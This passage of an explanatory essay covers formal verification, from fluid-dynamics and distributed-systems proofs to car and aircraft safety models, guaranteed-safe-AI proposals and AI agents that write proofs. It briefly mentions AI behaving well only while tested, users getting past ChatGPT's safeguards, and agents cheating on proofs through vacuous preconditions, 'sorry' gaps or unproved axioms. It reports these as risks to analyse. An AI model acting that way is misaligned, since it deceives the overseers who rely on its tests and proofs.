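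The crash had a simpler cause. If the recorded size of an archive's contents is several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), lean-zip tries to allocate that much memory and stops when the allocation fails. The ordinary unzip program first compares the recorded size with the size of the file. The same check in lean-zip would have blocked both attacks, because in both the unverified archive reader passed on a number it should have rejected.

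The attack mostly tested the Lean language and its runtime, so the clean result for the verified code is weaker evidence for the proofs than it looks. Lean prevents most memory errors even without proofs, and an unverified Lean program might have done equally well. The fuzzing tools also looked for crashes and misuse of memory, and might not have detected it if lean-zip unpacked a file incorrectly.

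### A valid proof of a different statement

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The problem asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, so that an initially smooth flow reaches unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's system proved that they can. According to the International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 agents worked on the proof, and another model then spent 17 hours writing a version in Lean. OpenAI published both and described the Lean code as a formalisation of the paper's results.

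In October, Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues showed that the two do not match. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) gives the example of Lemma 8.6, where the paper claims a stronger estimate than the Lean code proves. The Lean code also often places stronger conditions on the derivatives of functions than the paper does. A theorem with stronger conditions applies to fewer cases. In simplified form, if A is the paper's condition, B the additional one and C the conclusion, then:

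> The paper states: if A, then C.
>
> Lean checked: if A and B, then C.

The lower statement can be true while the upper one is false, because some function may satisfy A but not B. Lean verified every step of the code, but it cannot detect such a difference because it has no access to the paper. Hansen's team concludes that the Lean proof does not guarantee that the paper's proof is correct.

This does not put the solution in doubt. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. To trust the result, a mathematician needs to check only that the final Lean theorem, with its definitions, expresses the original problem. The intermediate Lean lemmas do not have to match those in the paper. But anyone who uses the paper's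 Lemma 8.6 elsewhere, believing that a computer has checked it, would be mistaken.

Readers have good reason to rely on the Lean proof, because the paper is 166 pages long and very hard to follow. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed it was technically correct but had learned little from it. The risk is that the Lean code might not match the paper. Software companies run the same risk when they prove one version of a program correct and sell another. Amazon compares the two versions of Cedar to catch such differences, but nobody can run a mathematical paper to check its output against the Lean code.

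### Did proof make these systems more reliable?

The strongest evidence that verification prevented errors comes from the protocols in the three distributed systems. Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for errors there and found none. They also examined a year of bug reports from four unverified systems in wide use and found 12 protocol errors, with at least one in each system. The researchers attribute the difference to redundancy. One programming mistake is enough to cause a failure in ordinary code, but proved code fails only if the specification or the tools also contain a mistake that hides the programmer's.

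The researchers acknowledge that the comparison has limits. Three of the four unverified systems were much larger than the verified ones, and all four had many more users to report bugs, while the verified systems were research prototypes. Jones (2017), in a mailing-list post titled *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, objected that verification should be compared with other ways of improving software, to see which produces the most reliable program with the same resources. Nobody tested this. A team that had spent the same resources on testing might also have removed most of the errors in the protocols, although the DynamoDB error that Amazon's tests and reviews missed suggests that some would have remained.

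The bug reports also show that a company that verified only the protocol would have prevented few of the failures its customers reported. Of the 555 bugs in the sample, 12 (about 2 per cent) were protocol errors, while 230 were in the code that stores data on a single computer and 160 were in the management tools. Protocol errors may still deserve more effort than their number suggests, because they can be unusually serious and hard to find.

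The errors at the edges were serious for customers too. Nine of the 11 bugs in the shim layers could crash or hang a server, and these systems exist mainly to keep working when something goes wrong. If a proof closes off one part of a program, attackers can also try another, such as the archive reader or the runtime.

The proofs still left much less code to search for bugs. The specifications, shim layers and auxiliary tools that contained the 16 bugs typically came to only a few hundred lines, in systems of 20,000 to 54,000 lines. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for these parts that detect 13 of the 16. One test disables random pieces of the program and checks whether the proof still passes. If it does, the specification may not require what those pieces do, as with IronFleet's repeated requests.

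Developers can also extend the proof. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components of the three systems, and the researchers found no bugs in its shim layer. Its developers had proved that every message would fit into a network packet, a limit that caused two of Verdi's failures. At the other extreme, teams that verify only a design leave all the code unproved. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* reports errors in programs based on Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements, even though the core of Raft has a formal specification. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in such findings, but it thinks programmers without the specification would have made far more mistakes.

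## Can the physical world be written into a specification?

The Verdi proofs assumed that a server keeps what it has written to disk. A proof about a car or an aircraft has to assume much more, because the outcome also depends on brakes, weather and other people. Engineers can still prove useful properties of such machines if they describe the motion in equations and set limits on whatever they cannot predict.

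Researchers call these machines *hybrid systems* because they combine separate decisions, such as when to brake, with continuous motion. Differential equations describe how fast quantities such as position and speed change. When a driver's or pilot's actions can't be known in advance, the model allows any action within a stated range, and the proof has to cover the whole range.

### The distance between two cars

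In 2017 researchers at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of mathematical rules for self-driving cars. One rule gives the distance a car must keep from the car in front so that it can always stop in time:

> d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + ρa)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

Here v is the speed of the rear car and w is the speed of the front car. The formula assumes that the front car brakes as hard as it can, at B. The rear car takes time ρ to react and, in the worst case, accelerates at a until then. It covers vρ + aρ²/2 before it starts to brake, when its speed is v + ρa. If it then brakes at b, the least braking the rule allows, it needs another (v + ρa)²/(2b) to stop. The front car covers w²/(2B) while stopping, so the rear car has that much more road to stop in.

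Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, a = 3 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². If b is 4 m/s², the safe distance is 15 + 0.4 + 124.0 − 56.3, or about 83 metres. If b is 6 m/s², it is about 42 metres.

The formula compares the places where the two cars stop, which is enough only if b is no greater than B. If a rear car at 30 m/s brakes at 8 m/s² and a front car at 20 m/s brakes at 4 m/s², with no reaction time, the formula gives a safe distance of 6.25 metres. But the rear car gains 12.5 metres before their speeds are equal, so they would collide while both were still moving. Anyone who tried to prove the formula would fail on this case and have to add the missing condition.

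Even with that condition, somebody has to choose the numbers. A carmaker that sets b at 4 m/s² allows for worn tyres on a wet road, but leaves a gap that other drivers will keep pulling into. A lane also carries fewer cars, about 1,200 an hour with b = 4 compared with about 2,300 with b = 6, if every car is five metres long and keeps exactly the required distance.

The value of B is just as debatable. If the front car hits a parked lorry, it stops almost at once, and with b = 4 the rear car needs about 139 metres. The rule does not require that distance, because it is meant to ensure that a self-driving car never causes an accident, which is a weaker goal than never being in one. People who disagree about safe driving can use the formula to find exactly where they disagree, but to settle the matter they have to measure brakes and decide how much risk to accept.

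### Advice to pilots: the ACAS X proofs

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to prevent mid-air collisions between large aircraft. When another aircraft, called the intruder, comes too close, the system tells the pilot to climb, to descend, or to avoid one of the two. It looks up its advice in a very large table of scores that a computer optimised in advance. The optimisation gave a large penalty to near-collisions and a small one to disturbing the pilot. A near-collision means the intruder is within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

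The ACAS X table is too big and irregular for a direct proof. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) started from the motion of the aircraft instead. For each piece of advice, they worked out a *safe region*, a set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advice cannot have a near-collision. They proved that these regions were correct and then compared them with the table.

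In the simplest version of the model, the two aircraft fly straight towards each other. If r is the horizontal distance between them, c the speed at which it shrinks, h the intruder's height above the pilot's own aircraft, v the own aircraft's vertical speed relative to the intruder, and a its vertical acceleration, the equations are:

> r′ = −c, h′ = −v, v′ = a

The mark ′ stands for the rate of change. The pilot may choose any acceleration, as long as the aircraft moves towards the advised vertical speed at no less than a stated rate, typically a quarter of g, the acceleration due to gravity. The theorem says:

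> If the aircraft start in the safe region for the current advice, and the system gives new advice only when they are in the safe region for that advice, then |r| > 500 feet or |h| > 100 feet at every later moment.

Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height, and the system tells one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. A pilot who reacts at once will have climbed 100 feet after about 5.6 seconds, so the advice is safe if the intruder needs longer than that to come within 500 feet. But if the model allows for a pilot who takes three seconds to react, and who accelerates downwards at a third of g in the meantime, the time needed rises to about 17 seconds. As with the cars, the result depends heavily on the assumptions about human reactions.

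Jeannin and his colleagues proved the theorem in KeYmaera, a proof assistant for hybrid systems. They wrote the safe regions in two ways. One version refers to every future moment, which suits the proof, and the other is a list of inequalities that a computer can check quickly. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, report that their first attempt at the proof, which used only the inequalities, was significantly harder. They had to construct the inequalities by hand from the geometry, because known algorithms could not derive them in a reasonable time, and then prove that the two versions were equivalent. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses the two versions as a test case for transferring a safety theorem from one version of a model to another.

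The comparison covered 648,591,384,375 entries in the table. Assuming a three-second delay, about 15.2 billion of them, or 2.3 per cent, gave advice that was not provably safe when provably safe advice was available. The remaining 97.7 per cent includes situations in which no advice was provably safe, such as when two aircraft are already too close to avoid each other, so it is not a measure of safety.

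A second comparison, assuming the pilot reacts at once, found about 15.6 billion such entries. In one of these, the pilot's aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. The intruder, 1,200 feet higher and 4,000 feet away, is descending at the same rate. Without any advice, the aircraft would pass each other's height about ten seconds before they met. But the table's advice is not to climb, so the pilot levels off, and about 20 seconds later the two aircraft pass 67 feet apart. The developers traced this to a poor estimate of timing and began improving it. They had also found a similar case on their own through simulation, so some of these errors could have been found without a proof.

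Many of the other cases are harmless, because ACAS X can correct its advice a few seconds later. In 2016 Jeannin and colleagues proved larger regions safe by allowing for one such correction. This reduced the number of suspect entries from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on what they assumed about the pilot. The check took about eight days on a cluster of ten computers.

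The comparison was still a test of the table, not a proof about it. It did not cover the values that ACAS X calculates between entries in flight. It also assumed perfect sensors and left out adjustments that the real system makes near the ground. The model had a single intruder flying in a straight line, so the theorem does not cover one that turns, much as the braking logic of the plane at Warsaw did not allow for weight on only one leg. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) treats the encounter as a game in which the intruder makes its own decisions. Pilots may also ignore advice. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed an air traffic controller whose instruction contradicted the warning system that preceded ACAS X.

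### Checking the model while the machine runs

Engineers can check during operation whether the assumptions of a proof still hold. The ModelPlex method (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives a monitor for this check from the model used in the proof. The monitor compares successive measurements. If the model allows the machine to get from the first state to the second, the proof still applies. If not, the monitor switches to a fallback action, such as braking.

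A monitor can also check a command before the machine carries it out, so the program that proposes the command does not need to be verified. Slides for the 2014 version of Mitsch and Platzer's *ModelPlex* call this approach "Simplex for Hybrid System Models", after an older design in which a simple, trusted controller can take over from a more capable one. Jeannin and colleagues discussed a similar approach with the developers of ACAS X that would make it unnecessary to verify the system's advice table. The system would look up its advice as usual, check it against the safe regions, and replace it if it failed the check and safer advice existed.

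However, a monitor may detect a false assumption too late. Suppose a car follows at 42 metres, a distance based on braking at 6 m/s², but its worn brakes manage only 4 m/s². When the car in front brakes, the monitor can detect the problem within a tenth of a second of braking, because the following car has slowed by 0.4 m/s instead of 0.6. By then the car is already braking as hard as it can, and it is 41 metres closer than it needs to be to stop in time. It hits the car in front at about 18 m/s, or 65 km/h.

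The monitor therefore has to raise the alarm while the fallback still works. One way is to model disturbances, such as a gust of wind or a slippery patch of road, up to a chosen limit and prove that the fallback can handle all of them. At each check, the monitor calculates whether the machine would still be safe if the worst allowed disturbance lasted until the next check. This reduces performance, since the car has to keep a longer distance even when the brakes are fine.

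The monitor is itself a program and could contain mistakes. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) turn a proved model into an executable controller with verified monitors, using three proof assistants to reduce the trusted base. They tested the result on ordinary commercial robots. The main remaining assumption is that the physical model is faithful. The monitors check this as the robot moves, but only through its sensors.

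### Why nobody can specify a pedestrian

The formula for following distance takes the position of the front car as given. A self-driving car has to work out that position from camera images and other signals, and also has to recognise people. An image is a list of millions of numbers, and no known formula separates the lists that show a pedestrian from those that don't. Such a formula would have to count a child in a dinosaur costume and someone bent over a pushchair as pedestrians, but not a life-size photograph of a person on a bus shelter.

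Developers train a neural network on labelled images instead of writing a definition of a pedestrian. A neural network is a long calculation, and during training a computer adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until the results mostly match the labels. Proving that the network recognises pedestrians correctly would require an independent definition to compare it with. The labelled images cannot serve as that definition, because they cover only situations that someone has photographed.

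Verification tools can prove narrower properties of a network. Many networks consist of units that add up weighted inputs and output the sum if it is positive, and zero otherwise. For any given combination of zero and nonzero units, the network reduces to a linear formula that a solver can check. The difficulty is the number of combinations. Researchers have trained small networks to replace the table in ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones. Each network has 300 units, and therefore 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Tools such as Reluplex and Marabou avoid trying them one by one. For example, if a tool can calculate that a unit's sum lies between 0.1 and 0.5 for all the inputs in question, it can discard every combination in which that unit outputs zero.

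Genin, Papusha and colleagues report in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* that researchers have verified about 50 safety-related properties of these networks. One is that the network gives no alert if the intruding aircraft is distant and much slower. Such properties can be specified because the inputs are distances, speeds and angles, which have agreed meanings. Even so, Genin's team names the cumulative effect of many decisions as a major difficulty. A series of outputs may lead to a collision even if each one satisfies its property.

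For images, the usual property is *local robustness*. Given a particular image x₀ and a small number ε, it states:

> If every pixel of x is within ε of the same pixel of x₀, the network gives x and x₀ the same label.

A proof of local robustness rules out some attacks in which tiny changes to an image alter the result. But if the network labels a pedestrian as a road sign, the proof shows only that tiny changes won't alter that wrong label. And when the pedestrian takes a step, many pixels change by much more than the proof's limit, ε, so the proof no longer applies.

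Networks that control machines are a better subject, because their task can be stated in terms of motion. Nora Ammann, who directs a British research programme on verified AI, recommends *neural certificates* in her thesis of May 2026 (Ammann, *Safeguarded AI*). A second network learns a function C that gives a number for every state of the machine, and a tool then tries to prove three things about it:

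C(x) ≤ 0 for every state x in which the machine may start, and C(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x. C never rises above 0 from a state where it is 0 or less.

Together these imply that the machine can never reach an unsafe state. Finding C may take a lot of computing, but checking it is much easier. Ammann thinks a direct proof may be infeasible for something like a network that controls a power grid. The certificate still depends on the equations for the grid, and it does not help with recognising pedestrians.

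Language models are much larger. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small model with a few billion weights is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. He adds that tools often treat computer arithmetic as exact, although rounding errors cause faults in real models.

One way round the problem is to specify the whole vehicle's behaviour but not its perception. "The car never hits anyone" is meaningful even if no formula defines a pedestrian, because investigators can tell afterwards whether the car hit someone. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, recommend this approach, but a proof then needs a limit on how often the perception system fails. They suggest that independent sensors can provide one. If a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian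 in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both miss only one in a million. But if something like heavy rain makes both sensors miss in one case in 10,000, the combined rate is at least 100 times worse than calculated. Engineers can discover this only by measuring how often the sensors fail together.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and his colleagues want to apply the same approach to AI systems much more powerful than a driving program. They call an AI system *guaranteed safe* if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee based on three components. The *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* checks whether the system satisfies the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate that others can check.

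The world model includes what Jackson and Zave would call environment assumptions, while the safety specification is closer to a requirement, because it concerns effects in the world. The ACAS X work has simple versions of all three components: the equations of motion, the ban on near-collisions and the proof of the safe regions. The AI itself can be unintelligible, as the ACAS X table was, as long as something checks its output.

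The case for writing the physical world into a specification begins with the weakness of testing. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A more capable system might also recognise a test and behave well only during it. Dalrymple and his colleagues also write that if a car drives a million miles without intervention, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This overstates the car's reliability, since a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37 per cent chance of driving a million miles without a failure. To be 95 per cent confident, a tester would need about three million miles without a failure, and the result would hold only for similar roads and traffic.

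The guarantee can be a proof that harm is impossible, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that approaches such a limit as the computer runs for longer. The paper ranks verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read and check. Only levels 8 to 10 count as strong.

The model may be wrong too. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for this. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, and the system provably satisfies its specification in the model for n steps, then the probability that it does so in reality is at least:

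> (1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million, this is only 37 per cent after a million steps, which a controller acting ten times a second takes in about 28 hours. To keep the figure at 99.9 per cent, ε would have to be about one in a billion, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish that for a model of human behaviour. The paper suggests verifying a system for a limited time, then shutting it down or moving it to a safe mode unless somebody can verify it again. It also calls for a monitor and a trustworthy backup, because nobody can simply switch off the controller of a moving car.

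The paper proposes listing what people might do, without predicting what they will do. The verifier must then show that the system is safe whatever they choose, as the ACAS X proofs did for the pilot's acceleration. This approach needs no accurate theory of human behaviour, but if the model lets people do anything, almost every useful action by the system will look unsafe.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of AI more capable than people, because no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. In their plan, AI discovers useful algorithms, rewrites them as ordinary code and proves that the code is safe. They expect that the powerful programs people eventually run will generally not be neural networks, which seem too messy to verify. Special hardware would run only code that came with a proof,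 and DNA synthesis machines and drones would not operate without proofs of safety.

### The objections and the replies

Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one method among several, but he thinks papers like these claim too much. He argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time directly examining what could go wrong and why. Dalrymple and his colleagues reply that every safety argument depends on assumptions about the world and that a model at least makes them explicit. ACAS X is an example in their favor, since anyone can read the list of assumptions and object that intruder aircraft sometimes turn. But that list fills about a page. A model of how a chatbot's advice affects its users might be too long for anybody to review, in which case making its assumptions explicit would be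 of little use.

In the dispute over DNA synthesis, much depends on the exact claim. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving a piece of DNA safe for humans would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Scientists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has trillions of more complicated ones. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

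Defenders answer that the proposal was narrower. Dalrymple's team does mention machines that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens, which is a much easier property to verify. A verifier could in principle prove, without any model of the human body, that a machine's software rejects every sequence that matches a fixed list. The list would not contain a new virus, and someone might order harmless-looking pieces from several companies and join them. But the team's paper also describes a system that would use a model of how molecular structure relates to disease to verify that a sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a limit. The objection still applies to that system and to the one in *Provably safe systems*.

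Critics also ask why no such proofs exist already. A carmaker that could prove that its cars never crash would have an enormous advantage over its rivals, yet none has done so. Proofs about a spacecraft's software exclude certain programming errors, but not a broken component or an unexpected rock. The absence of such proofs is strong evidence against the claim that proof can rule out physical harm altogether. It is not evidence against the weaker claim that the probability of harm can be calculated under a stated model, which engineers do routinely. Dalrymple and his colleagues point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a better theory of engineering reduced the rate to under 0.4 per cent. Bridge engineers achieved this with approximate models and generous safety margins, without proving that a bridge could not fall.

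The paper also responds to the objection that the world is too complex to model. It argues that an AI could cause a catastrophe only by carrying out complicated plans reliably, and that if this is possible, sufficiently accurate models must be possible too. This argument is not convincing as it stands, because a planner needs to understand only one route to its goal, while a verifier has to exclude every route to harm. A model could therefore be accurate enough for the planner but not for the verifier.

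It is also hard to confirm that a proof applies to a particular machine. A laboratory could check a proof about a synthesis machine in seconds, but it could not easily confirm that the machine on its bench matches the design in the proof, down to the wiring. People who use an AI model over the internet cannot inspect the machine at all. Ammann lists this among the open problems of her programme. Tegmark and Omohundro rely on secure hardware, and one proposal is a device that erases its secret keys if somebody tampers with it. That would help, but the claim that the device always detects tampering is again a claim about the physical world.

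Hatfield-Dodds has a different objection to using AI only to write verified software. He thinks ordinary programs cannot match machine learning at what it does best, so companies would still want the unverified models. And even if a system only gives advice, someone can repeatedly ask it for the best next action and have a robot carry it out. He concludes that verified tools are worth having but cannot replace other work on AI safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* takes a similar view, recommending a portfolio of methods and saying that partial successes would be valuable. He disagrees more with Tegmark and Omohundro, who see verification as the only way to be certain of safety.

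### The British programme changes course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to the idea. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, first author on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and runs until the end of 2027. He wanted to show that AI could do valuable work in areas such as electricity grids, behind a "gatekeeper" that lets through only verified actions. ARIA hoped that success would persuade others to release powerful AI only in this form. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (April 2025) announced that nine British teams would work on applications.

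Seven months later ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to develop machine learning for the gatekeeper. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. He thought ARIA would more likely than not have rejected every applicant. The money went to the programme's software tools, which are meant to help many AI agents write models and proofs and to help people review them.

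ARIA then dropped a planned second round of physical applications but let the first projects finish. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Dalrymple remains as an adviser.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA is giving £22 million to eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices, and accepts new proposals on a rolling basis. On the programme's funding page, ARIA asks for important software components with machine-checked proofs of their main security properties, under clearly stated assumptions. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each verified system, as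 attackers did in DARPA's HACMS programme.

ARIA has moved its programme from problems such as balancing a power grid, where a model has to include weather and demand, to software, where people already know how to write some useful specifications. The reasons it gives are the speed of AI progress and the urgency of defending computers, not the failure of a physical application. One of the early teams is still working on pharmaceutical supply chains. It has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of their processes, and is now testing the approach with companies.

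Ammann wants to return to physical systems as the tools improve. She describes a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller whose combined behaviour would be certified. This is essentially the ModelPlex design on a larger scale. She has left open whether there will be another call for applications in 2027, the programme's last year.

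## How much cheaper has AI made proof?

The rapid progress that changed ARIA's plans also showed in proofs about real software. In 2026, agents built on general AI models finished some of these proofs in weeks, including one about ten times as long as all the proofs the seL4 team had reported. The agents clearly saved a lot of human work, but the amount is hard to measure because each project proved something different and few have a comparable human effort.

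### How an agent proves a theorem

An agent receives a statement in the language of a proof assistant, writes a proof and runs the checker. If the checker finds a mistake, it returns an error message and the goals that are still unproved. The agent then edits the proof and tries again, often many times.

*Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) describes CoCo-Prover, which divides this work among several agents. Ordinary Lean automation handles routine goals without using model time. A routing agent decides how much effort to put into the rest. One agent writes proofs, while another proposes lemmas that several goals could share, and the system tests these lemmas on random values before trying to prove them. After a failed attempt, a reviewing agent looks for a counterexample in case the goal is false. If an earlier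 step was wrong, the system returns to the last point that does not depend on that step.

Sometimes the agent has to change the specification as well. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Function Contracts and Beyond*, give the example of a C function that counts the elements of a list by starting at zero and adding one for each. The specification requires the result to equal the length of the list. That looks right, but the proof gets stuck at the addition. A C integer usually cannot exceed 2,147,483,647, and the language does not define what happens if a program goes past the limit. Further attempts cannot help, since the statement is false for longer lists. The proof needs a precondition:

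> length of the list ≤ 2³¹ − 1

Nobody has to trust the agent's reasoning, because a separate program checks the proof. In Lean, a small component called the *kernel* checks every inference. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* that people don't have to trust the agent's lemmas or loop invariants either, since Lean checks those too. This matters for the cost because invariants took up most of the first stage of the seL4 proof.

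The kernel could contain a bug, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. Mathematicians already rely on the kernel for proofs that no one can read. The Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes how Levent Alpöge of Anthropic worked with the language model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in November 2026. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. A day after the announcement, the Lean Focused Research Organisation (Lean FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean, had run the proof through the checker and declared "full confidence" in it.

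An agent that is free to change the statement can still cheat or go wrong. The limit on the list's length was a sensible change, but the checker would also have accepted a precondition that no list satisfies. Lean also lets a user leave a gap in a proof with the word "sorry", or add an unproved axiom. A team therefore has to settle the statement before the agents start or review it afterwards, and must check that the proof contains neither. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is easy to check, because it takes only a few lines on top of Lean's mathematical library and mathematicians agree on it, but a statement about software is far longer.

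### AlphaProof Code

The Signal protocol encrypts messages in the Signal app, WhatsApp and Google Messages. On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its agents had proved important security properties of libsignal, the protocol's reference implementation. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that nobody had previously verified the implementation of such a widely deployed protocol by any method.

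*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the system of the same name that did this, which has three main components. An agent helps people write specifications in Lean. A mathematical description of AArch64, the instruction set of most phones, defines what each machine instruction does. A team of agents then writes the proofs without human help, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel has checked it against the approved specification. For Signal, researchers worked with several models to write the security goals in Lean, and human experts reviewed every specification.

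The proofs cover the handshake, in which two devices agree on a secret key, and the Triple Ratchet, which keeps replacing the keys during a conversation. An attacker who steals the current keys should not be able to read earlier messages. Later messages should become safe again once the attacker has lost access and the devices have exchanged fresh secrets. The team proved these properties against attackers with ordinary computers, assuming that the underlying cryptographic functions are secure. Against future attackers with quantum computers, it proved only that the handshake stays secret, using a *symbolic* model, which treats encryption as unbreakable without the right key.

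These are proofs about compiled machine code. The proofs for the Wi-Fi protocol WPA2 covered only its design, so they could not rule out code that installed a key of zeros. Working on machine code closes that kind of gap and removes the need to trust the compiler, but it makes the proof much longer. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports 1.2 million lines of Lean for reasoning about the protocol and 5.3 million for the machine code.

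The sum matches the total of about 6.5 million lines in Chaudhuri and colleagues' paper. That total is the one to use, although other figures circulate because DeepMind's announcement is inconsistent. The short description of Kohli and Chaudhuri's *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (2026) gives "over three million lines", while the body, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, gives "over six million". The lower figure may date from an earlier stage of the work.

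Lean checks the six million lines, so nobody needs to read them. But people must read the roughly 26,000 trusted lines that the proof depends on, which describe the security goals and the processor. These are about as long as two or three paperbacks and much harder to read. Agents reviewed the finished work and marked about 1 per cent of the code for people to examine more closely. If the agents and the reviewers all miss a wrong definition in the trusted lines, Lean will not catch it.

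The result is also narrower than some coverage suggests, including Tom's Hardware's conclusion that Signal is safe. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the agents verified a harness, a small command-line program that uses libsignal to set up one-to-one sessions and exchange messages. They did not verify the app or the whole library. Libnanews' *Signal* adds that the proof only assumes how low-level cryptographic components behave.

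The proof also leaves out key generation. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) cites a 2008 security warning that Debian's version of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, produced predictable random numbers. An attacker who can guess a key does not need to break the protocol. Malicious code elsewhere in the app could also copy messages before they are encrypted, as Tom's Hardware acknowledges.

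The researchers found no new vulnerabilities. To check whether their method could tell good code from bad, they put two long-fixed bugs back into test versions of the program. For each version, the system produced a machine-checked proof that the program violated one of the symbolic security theorems. This is stronger evidence than a failed proof attempt, because agents can also fail to prove true statements. The theorems are therefore strong enough to exclude at least these two bugs. But the team already knew about both, so the test does not show how many unknown bugs the specifications would exclude.

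The verification took four weeks, and most of the effort went into specifications. The seL4 team, by contrast, had spent far more effort on the proof than on the specifications. The DeepMind team wrote that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". They also called writing specifications against real code "a stress test for the literature", presumably because published descriptions of a protocol leave out details that a program needs.

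### SafeJIT: one researcher and a compiler

Gabriel Ebner of Microsoft Research chose a harder kind of program to verify, but a simpler property. Browsers speed up JavaScript with a just-in-time (JIT) compiler, which produces machine code while a program runs. If an addition has so far involved only small whole numbers, the compiler produces fast code for adding whole numbers, preceded by a check that the next values are also whole numbers. If the compiler wrongly leaves out such a check, an attacker may be able to pass off a number as a memory address. *SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) cites Microsoft's finding that about 45 per cent of the vulnerabilities reported since 2019 in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, involved its JIT compilers.

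SafeJIT is a small JavaScript engine in about 6,500 lines of C. The theorem covers its compiled program and all the machine code that the program can generate:

> For every input and at every moment, the engine has either exited or can take another step.

In the underlying model of a Linux process, a program that does something forbidden, such as reading memory it does not have, cannot take another step. The theorem therefore rules out crashes of this kind. An engine that computed 2 + 2 as 5 would still satisfy the theorem, so a test suite also compares SafeJIT's results with those of Node.js, an established JavaScript system.

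Attempting the proof exposed problems in the engine. SafeJIT stores each value in 64 bits and uses the top 16 to mark its type, which leaves 48 for a memory address. The code relied on all addresses being below 2⁴⁷, which was not always guaranteed. The engine also did not check that the processor had discarded old instructions from its cache before running new ones.

Agents wrote the engine, the proofs and the tools under Ebner's guidance. An initial version for one type of processor took about ten working days, and the full work for two types took four weeks. The proof runs to 485,000 lines, about 75 times the length of the C code, compared with 19 times for seL4. Ebner writes that such a ratio would be impractical for people but is feasible for agents. A long proof therefore no longer implies a lot of human work.

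SafeJIT is a demonstration, and its version of JavaScript lacks common features such as exceptions. Ebner has not yet released the proofs, so outsiders cannot replay them. Outsiders will also have to examine the model of a Linux process, because if the model allows something that real Linux forbids, SafeJIT could crash without contradicting the theorem.

### Cryptographic code that people already use

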